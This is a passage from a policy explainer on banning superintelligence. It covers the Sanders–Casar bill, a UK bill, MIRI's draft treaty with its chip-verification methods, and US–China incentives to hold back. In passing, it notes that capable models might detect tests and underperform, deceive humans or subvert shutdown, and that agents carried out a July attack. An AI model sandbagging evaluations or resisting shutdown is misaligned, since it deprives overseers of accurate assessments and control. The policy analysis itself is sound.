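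**Regulators lack staff.** The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Illinois has even less capacity to oversee complex audits of companies based in other states. Bullock sees this as a reason to start early, because an agency needs years to build expertise and can't do it during a crisis. His argument supports passing even a flawed federal law if it provides money and the power to write detailed rules. But officials might not use either. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department would write many of the rules, has generally been sceptical of warnings about AI safety.

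The objection that development will move abroad is much stronger against a long halt in one country than against incident reports and audits, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. A company that finds one country's rules too costly could train its models in another. The EU partly addresses this by applying its rules to any company that sells a model there, wherever it trained the model. Few frontier developers would give up customers in Europe or the United States to avoid an audit. A strict licensing system would give them more reason to leave, and no domestic law can reach a foreign developer that neither needs the country's customers nor depends on its chips.

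## Could a law ban superintelligence, and what would it ban?

A legislature could ban superintelligence as it bans private nuclear weapons, but defining what the law bans would be hard. Lawmakers would have to describe a machine that nobody has built, precisely enough for engineers to know whether their project is a crime. The definition would have to be broad enough to keep developers from building something dangerous just outside it, but not so broad that it outlaws products people already use.

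### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban mostly avoids this problem. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

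The signers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety says the signers include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

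Such different people could agree partly because the sentence leaves so much open. It does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support is enough. The Future of Life Institute still wants AI tools that help solve pressing problems, so its prohibition depends on telling those tools apart from superintelligence. A criminal law would have to define that difference, which a petition can leave to others.

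### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In the Senate it is S. 5493. It contains three restrictions:

1. a permanent ban on superintelligence;
2. a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence;
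3. a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely test for the second ability, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from weaker evidence.

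The first definition is narrower than the one in the earlier summary, which Sanders and Casar released on September 3. The summary's definition covered systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra may have met the summary's definition the day it was announced, but not necessarily the narrower one. Whether a law covered a given system would also depend heavily on whether a court compared it with typical adults or with the best specialists.

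The bill lists six precursor traits. Two reports on it, in Reason and in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), describe five of them:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
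- the capacity to modify its own functions.

When they announced the bill, the sponsors also said it would ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed traits. The ban covers internal deployment, so it would have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend on politics. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and issue lax rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could prolong the pause for years.

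After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before developing it and get approval before deploying it publicly. The department would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies that broke it would face forced dissolution and the loss of their charter, according to MeriTalk, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

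### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Congress has not passed the bill, but if it became law as written, the most capable current models would probably be illegal immediately.

Whether Anthropic's Claude has the first trait on the list, "greatly" accelerating research, depends on what a court measures. METR estimates that the overall pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra puts the boost to the researchers' own work at roughly tenfold, which is large by any standard.

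The word "automate" is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because the bill doesn't qualify it with an adverb. If it means automating the whole research process, Claude would probably be legal, since people still choose the company's goals and direct much of the work. If automating part of the process is enough, Claude would be illegal, and so would many weaker systems, such as the software that engineers have used for years to tune the settings of training runs.

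The sponsors seem to favor the broader reading. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Del Schlangen, who quotes these remarks in Reason, concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories are developing today. A court might read the traits more narrowly, but a model with even one of them would be illegal. The agents in the July attack could hack, and almost any good chatbot can write a convincing lie.

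Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would not pause small models without any of the traits, but it could still pause the leading general-purpose models people use. The ban on possession could also apply to a hobbyist who had downloaded a model that was good at hacking.

A vaguely worded ban could also end up covering very little, even if it appears to cover almost everything. American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and they tend to resolve serious doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favor.

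Some supporters of the bill may want it to outlaw today's best models, since Sanders argues that companies are already losing control of them. But they would then have to defend it as an immediate halt to frontier AI rather than a ban on a future system.

### Capability, training size or research activity

Lawmakers could decide which systems to ban by what a system can do, how much computing went into training it, or what researchers use it for. The hypothetical systems below show how much this choice matters.

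| System | Ban on precursor traits | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban on AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model with no precursor traits, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed | Caught | Allowed |
| Specialized hacking model, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frontier model able to do AI research but used only by outside customers for other work, 10²⁶ FLOP | Caught | Caught | Allowed |
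| Agents that run AI experiments in a laboratory, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Caught | Allowed | Caught |

A rule based on capabilities targets the danger most directly, and better algorithms don't weaken it. But developers can't measure an ability until training has produced it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company that tested its new model and found a forbidden trait would already possess an illegal system. That could discourage testing unless the law protected companies that promptly reported and removed the trait. A capable model might also detect a test and perform below its ability.

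A limit on training compute avoids these problems and gives a prosecutor a number to prove. However, it also covers harmless models and, as algorithms improve, misses a growing number of dangerous ones. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary of legislation, the testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal partly allows for this. It defines advanced AI as any system trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lets the energy secretary propose another definition for Congress to approve. The bill defines superintelligence separately, by abilities such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

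Lawmakers can also limit computing power before anyone begins a training run. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have high-powered server racks or certain kinds of liquid cooling. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts could power about 14,000 of them. At full speed, these chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in just over eight days.

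Buildings are hard to hide, which makes a construction ban easier to enforce than a ban on an ability. But existing data centers could keep running, and several are far larger than 20 megawatts, so the moratorium would slow the growth of AI without prohibiting superintelligence. Some conditions for lifting it also have little to do with losing control of AI. Congress would first have to pass laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products, share AI's profits with the public, protect consumers from higher electricity bills and guarantee union jobs at new data centers. These demands might attract people who care more about jobs or power prices than about extinction, but they would make the moratorium harder to lift even if scientists solved the safety problem. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

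The third approach is to forbid the research that might lead to superintelligence. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. But Schlangen found that that bill mentions RSI only once and never defines it.

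A narrower bill would therefore have to supply the definition that the broader one lacks. It could set a speed limit like the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress. But METR and Anthropic drew different conclusions from similar evidence about that threshold, and a criminal trial would be a poor place to settle such a disagreement. The law could instead forbid specific practices, such as letting agents design and launch training runs without a person's approval. Inspectors could check company records for those approvals, but an employee could satisfy the rule by approving every request without careful review, which would add no safety.

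Even if a law banned using AI to build better AI, developers might still reach superintelligence through larger training runs, a new kind of AI, or large groups of agents working together. But this ban would disrupt ordinary users much less than the existing bill, because they could keep using current models for everything else.

Lawmakers could also combine the three. Training size could determine which developers must accept inspections, and published tests could determine which abilities they must not build. The Sanders–Casar bill already uses size for its pause and capability for its ban. It most needs a measurable level for each precursor trait, so that developers know the limit before they reach it. The tests would need frequent updates, and developers might learn to train models to score low on them despite having the banned abilities.

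### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, as the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some people in the industry support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and so did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself.

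Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". If advocacy groups that accept the danger will not endorse the bill, sceptical Republicans will be even harder to persuade.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would also create powers to monitor and control AI development. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would apply to at least one frontier developer.

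Three days later more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out, and the lack of government support makes this one even less likely to pass. Sobel argues that the bill will at least force ministers to reckon with the threat.

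### Objections to a ban

Some opponents think it is too early to regulate superintelligence. In May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared urgent calls to control AI much smarter than people to a demand, in 1925, to work out how to control airliners that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody had invented the jet engine yet. Engineers later made passenger jets safe through decades of gradual improvement.

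In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker gave an example of successful early regulation. In the 1980s, a British committee under Baroness Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, long before anyone could grow them for that long. But the rule worked partly because the limit was clear, and no superintelligence bill sets one as clear.

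LeCun's comparison has also become somewhat weaker since 2024, because AI now does a substantial part of AI research. His point about gradual improvement is harder to answer, because it fails only if the first serious accident could leave nobody alive to learn from it. After a plane crash, engineers are still alive to study the wreckage. Whether that would be true after a failure of superintelligence is one of the disputed steps in the argument that it is dangerous.

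A ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical progress. Daniel Castro, president of the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that he is also excited about medical breakthroughs, and that the bill leaves many AI systems alone. His reply holds for specialized medical programs, but not for drug research that relies on the leading general-purpose models if the precursor traits make those models illegal. A permanent ban would also give up the benefits of superintelligence even if scientists learned to build it safely, unless Congress changed the law. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids that problem because its prohibition can end.

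President Trump opposes limits because he sees AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September. Some people in the technology industry also object to an American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors want the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements, and want to use export controls to slow other countries down. Sanders's data-center bill would go further, barring exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so at first the bill would cut off American allies as well as China.

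Casar also argues that no other industry sets its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address what China would do during an American pause. A better reply to Trump is that his argument assumes the winner would control what it built. The first country to build superintelligence gains nothing if nobody can control it, but if somebody can, an American ban without a Chinese one could be a serious mistake.

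The last objection is that the criminal penalties, as Schlangen notes, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Almost anyone who trains a frontier model knows that it might be good at hacking or AI research, so engineers could risk prison for doing their ordinary jobs. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But people who build a bomb know what they are building, whereas AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. If the law punished only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by never testing for the forbidden traits.

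## How would an international halt work, and could cheating be detected?

A national ban does not bind developers in other countries. Under an international halt, governments would stop the largest training runs everywhere and check that other governments were doing the same, which diplomats call verification. The most detailed design is MIRI's draft treaty, which four of its researchers published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believed it would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it at that time, and they kept that claim when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The claim does not cover whether the United States and China would sign the treaty.

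### What governments would agree to

The United States and China would start the agreement and govern it through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Other countries could join later to gain access to AI chips, which non-members normally could not buy. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. The proposal cites the precedent of Taiwan's nuclear plants, which international inspectors visit even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

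The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability that the Sanders–Casar bill also names. Instead of trying to test for it, the agreement would treat any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
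| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The proposed ban would start slightly below the computation used to train capable models of August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal acknowledges that nobody knows at what size models become dangerous. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

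The agreement would also cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep larger clusters and use them remotely, but the chips would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and register the type, number and location of the chips. An appendix to the draft gives a slower schedule, in which governments find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but take two years to find the rest. Factories could make new AI chips only if they let inspectors track each one until it is installed in a declared facility.

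Inspectors would check that the chips inside these facilities were running existing models and not training large new ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The limits on research would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, and better AI chips and manufacturing methods. An international technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, could continue.

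A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could order up to 20 inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions, with military force as a last resort. But because the Council acts only by consensus, China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, gives a country no right to refuse one. However, no country has ever demanded an inspection under that provision, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author.

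The agreement is a pause with no end date, and it could last decades. The proposal suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that left to race would have little reason to comply with that condition. The paper acknowledges that North Korea quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

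### How far could an unmonitored cluster get?

During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that H100s achieve 40 percent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The largest unmonitored cluster would then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

and would reach the agreement's limits in the following times:

- 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
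- 10²³ FLOP: about six months
- 10²⁴ FLOP: about five years

The paper's own figures are 7.3 days for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. These assume that the chips run at 50 percent of their peak speed and use less precise numbers, which they process about twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, someone with 16 chips could easily complete a run that requires approval without getting it, but would need years to complete a prohibited one.

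Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for training to a tenth. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²³, and the 16 chips could train it in six months instead of five years. After another tenfold gain, it would take 10²² FLOP and 18 days, and a developer could train it legally without telling anyone.

How soon that might happen depends on the true rate of improvement within Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* supports the top of the range, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates near the bottom. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, the two tenfold gains would take two years.

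These figures describe progress without a halt. A ban on research would slow it, and the limit on training might too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain may come from using more computing, because some inventions pay off more in larger training runs. In an example from that work given by Epoch AI, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6 in very small runs and 26 in runs 30 times larger. If most gains are of this kind, a limit on training would also reduce the gains from better methods. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the size at which the ban would begin.

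Other gains come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Epoch AI describes a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. During a halt, people could still use today's best models to train others this way, so inspectors would have to check training data as well as the size of each run.

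If methods improved, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. But lower limits would force inspectors to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

### Finding and watching the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring chips in declared facilities, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the limits fell.

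Tracking new chips is the easiest part, because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, inspectors would need to watch SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that make the fast memory that AI chips require. They would also need access to China's own chip industry, which is smaller but growing.

Several verification methods are already used for other purposes, but those that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely are still in development.

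| Method | State in 2025 and 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Often miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s |
| Electricity records | In use | Other industries use power in a similar pattern |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites | Work only at known sites |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Routine in finance | Depend on an insider coming forward |
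| Location tracking through chip software | Possible on current chips only after an update | Owners can refuse the update, and a state could probably defeat it |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | Research | Existing chips would need refitting |
| Recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster | Research | Someone must still work out whether the activity was legal |

Satellites can find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It might fit in a 2,000-square-meter building, but it would need cooling towers that would look out of place there. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software examining satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the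 smaller ones.

Electricity records could narrow the search for secret data centers, but a steady load of 10 megawatts might also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant, so someone would have to inspect the site. MIRI's researchers suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has been turned into a data center.

Sales records can show how many chips are missing. Researchers at Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that a state trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips might succeed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

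A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be a serious violation because, at 40 percent of full speed, it could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. But the estimate of what satellites can miss relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Once inspectors know where chips are, they can monitor the chips fairly simply. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so a data center with slow network cables could serve customers but not train large models. Inspectors could also measure power use or rerun a sample of the work the operator declared. Nuclear inspectors already operate more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

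More advanced methods would make inspections cheaper and less intrusive. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that strong controls inside chips were two to five years away, but in late 2025, a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording what goes in and out of a cluster, so that rivals would not have to trust each other's chips. The record would be only raw evidence, and other tools would have to determine whether the activity was legal. Until such methods are ready, the draft would rely on inspectors with constant physical access, which military and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give.

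Whistleblowers may be the best way to find what satellites miss, because a secret data center needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would offer informants and their families asylum, because exposing a secret government project could put them in danger at home.

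### Smuggled and scattered chips

American export controls show that chip tracking can fail. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

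Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. But Huang (2026) conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "no company alone can stop smuggling". MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A tenth of the lower figure, or 10,000 chips, would be enough for the hidden site described above.

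Smuggling might be less of a problem under a treaty than it has been under export controls. Export controls are meant to keep chips out of a country whose companies want them and whose government has little reason to help. Under the agreement, China could buy chips legally and would have to help search for undeclared ones. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if nobody could add to it. Chips that smugglers have already moved are the harder problem. As Barnett points out, they may have no sales or financial records for investigators to follow, and a government that wanted a secret project could start with them.

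Someone could also spread the work over many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they lost no speed by being spread out, or in 36 days if they lost half their speed. This would be illegal, because under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster even if they are in different cities, but it would be difficult to detect.

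Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic. A skilled group might disguise the traffic, and lower size limits would bring more ordinary laboratories and businesses under inspection. This is why the draft would ban research into training across scattered sites, even though that research would also help people who don't intend to build superintelligence.

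### Published models and forbidden research

Restricting chips does much less to control models that already exist. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a small cluster can run them. The draft accepts that people will keep using these models and prohibits only large amounts of further training. Someone with 16 H100s could reach that limit in about six months.

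That is tolerable only if no published model is dangerous or could be made dangerous with modest further training. Barnett argues that governments have to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, even in private. Once others knew that such a model existed, its owner might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run the model.

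Research may be the hardest activity to police. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the inventions behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its inventions were useful.

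Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Governments could quickly begin interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and requiring employees to certify that their companies are following the rules. They could also use AI to screen code for forbidden work, but they would have to make sure nobody could fool or sabotage the screening. Inspectors in declared data centers could look for unfamiliar training methods, which would keep a secret research group from applying its findings on the largest clusters.

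A ban on this research would be more effective because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do it, and most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the researchers who carried on would concentrate on the most promising ideas.

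Unlike counting chips, the ban would require governments to monitor what scientists work on, and Scher warns that they could use the same powers to suppress dissent or legitimate research. He is also unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify.

### Is the design sufficient?

The paper's claim was probably too strong even in 2025. The paper acknowledged that inspectors might struggle to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and a cluster that size could complete a prohibited training run in about a month. Its defense would be that a small secret project, cut off from published research and always at risk of exposure, is unlikely to get as far as superintelligence. This is reasonable, but it makes the agreement depend heavily on the research ban.

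The claim has since become harder to defend. The proposed limits were judged safe for the methods of mid-2025. If methods have since improved by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, training with 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what would have taken roughly 4 to 20 times as much computation in August 2025. To allow only the same abilities, governments would have to lower the threshold for the ban to between about 5 × 10²² and 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that lower threshold in 3 to 14 months, compared with five years for 10²⁴ FLOP.

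AI also now does much more of the research. The August 2025 paper reported no clear sign that running existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that today's models can speed it up substantially. Under an agreement signed today, inspectors would also have to check what people were asking existing models to do. Companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons and could screen for AI research too, but users can disguise their requests. A hidden data center would have no screening and fewer human employees who might report it.

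A halt could still slow AI development a great deal. It would stop the largest training runs at every known company, and a secret project would have fewer chips, fewer researchers and no open access to new ideas. It is much less certain whether a halt could last for decades, as proposed.

Governments could make a halt more likely to work before deciding whether to impose one. MIRI's researchers recommend that governments start tracking AI chips, fund the development of tamper-resistant controls, and run trial inspections using satellite data. Barnett argues that such steps would cost relatively little now, whereas widely scattered chips would be hard to round up later and better training methods would be almost impossible to take back.

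## Would rival governments agree to hold back?

Inspectors can reassure a government that its rival is keeping an agreement, but the United States and China would make one only if both would rather that neither built superintelligence than race to build it. Their preference depends mainly on how likely they think it is that the winner would lose control of its superintelligence.

### When two rivals would both rather stop

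If a country were sure it could control superintelligence, it would have no reason to stop a race it expected to win, but if it were sure of losing control, it would have no reason to race at all. The actual chance of keeping control is somewhere in between, and governments have to guess what it is.

Let p be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win the race to build it, and each scores the outcomes as follows, with 0 for a world in which both hold back. The scores are invented.

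- It wins and keeps control: +100
- Its rival wins and keeps control: −60
- Either country loses control: −1,000

The expected score for each country is then:

Both race: 20(1 − p) − 1,000p

Race alone: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p

Hold back alone: −60(1 − p) − 1,000p

The 20 in the first line is the average of +100 and −60.

| Believed chance of losing control (p) | Both hold back | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone |
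|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10 | 89 | −69 |
| 5% | 0 | −31 | 45 | −107 |
| 20% | 0 | −184 | −120 | −248 |

Below about 2 percent, both countries would rather race than stop together. Between 2 and 9 percent, both would prefer a joint halt, but each would gain by cheating, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties. Above 9 percent, neither would want to race even if the other had stopped, and each would need only good evidence that the other had.

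In every row, a country that holds back while its rival races does worse than one that joins the race, so a government can fear superintelligence and still refuse to stop first. But this result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race made both sides more careless and raised p from 20 percent to more than about 26 percent, holding back alone would be the better choice.

Both governments have to believe in the danger before they will agree to hold back. If one puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first will race, and the second will probably race too, despite the risk it sees. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic said in September 2026 that there was a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A president who accepted that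 figure would have good reason to seek a halt, but President Trump has called such fears a "hoax", as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* notes.

### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

On September 23, France convened a session of the UN Security Council on AI, where the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked governments for common rules. Amodei wanted them to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set shared standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. None of these measures would halt AI development. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new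 models since calling for a slower pace the week before.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, backed a single set of global safety standards and promised to make the subject central to Britain's G20 leadership in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology "cliques" and urged countries to promote open-source models, a policy that would be hard to reconcile with an agreement to keep the weights of dangerous models secret. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

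President Xi Jinping was in Washington the same week. Before the leaders' talks on AI, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese list says "AI".

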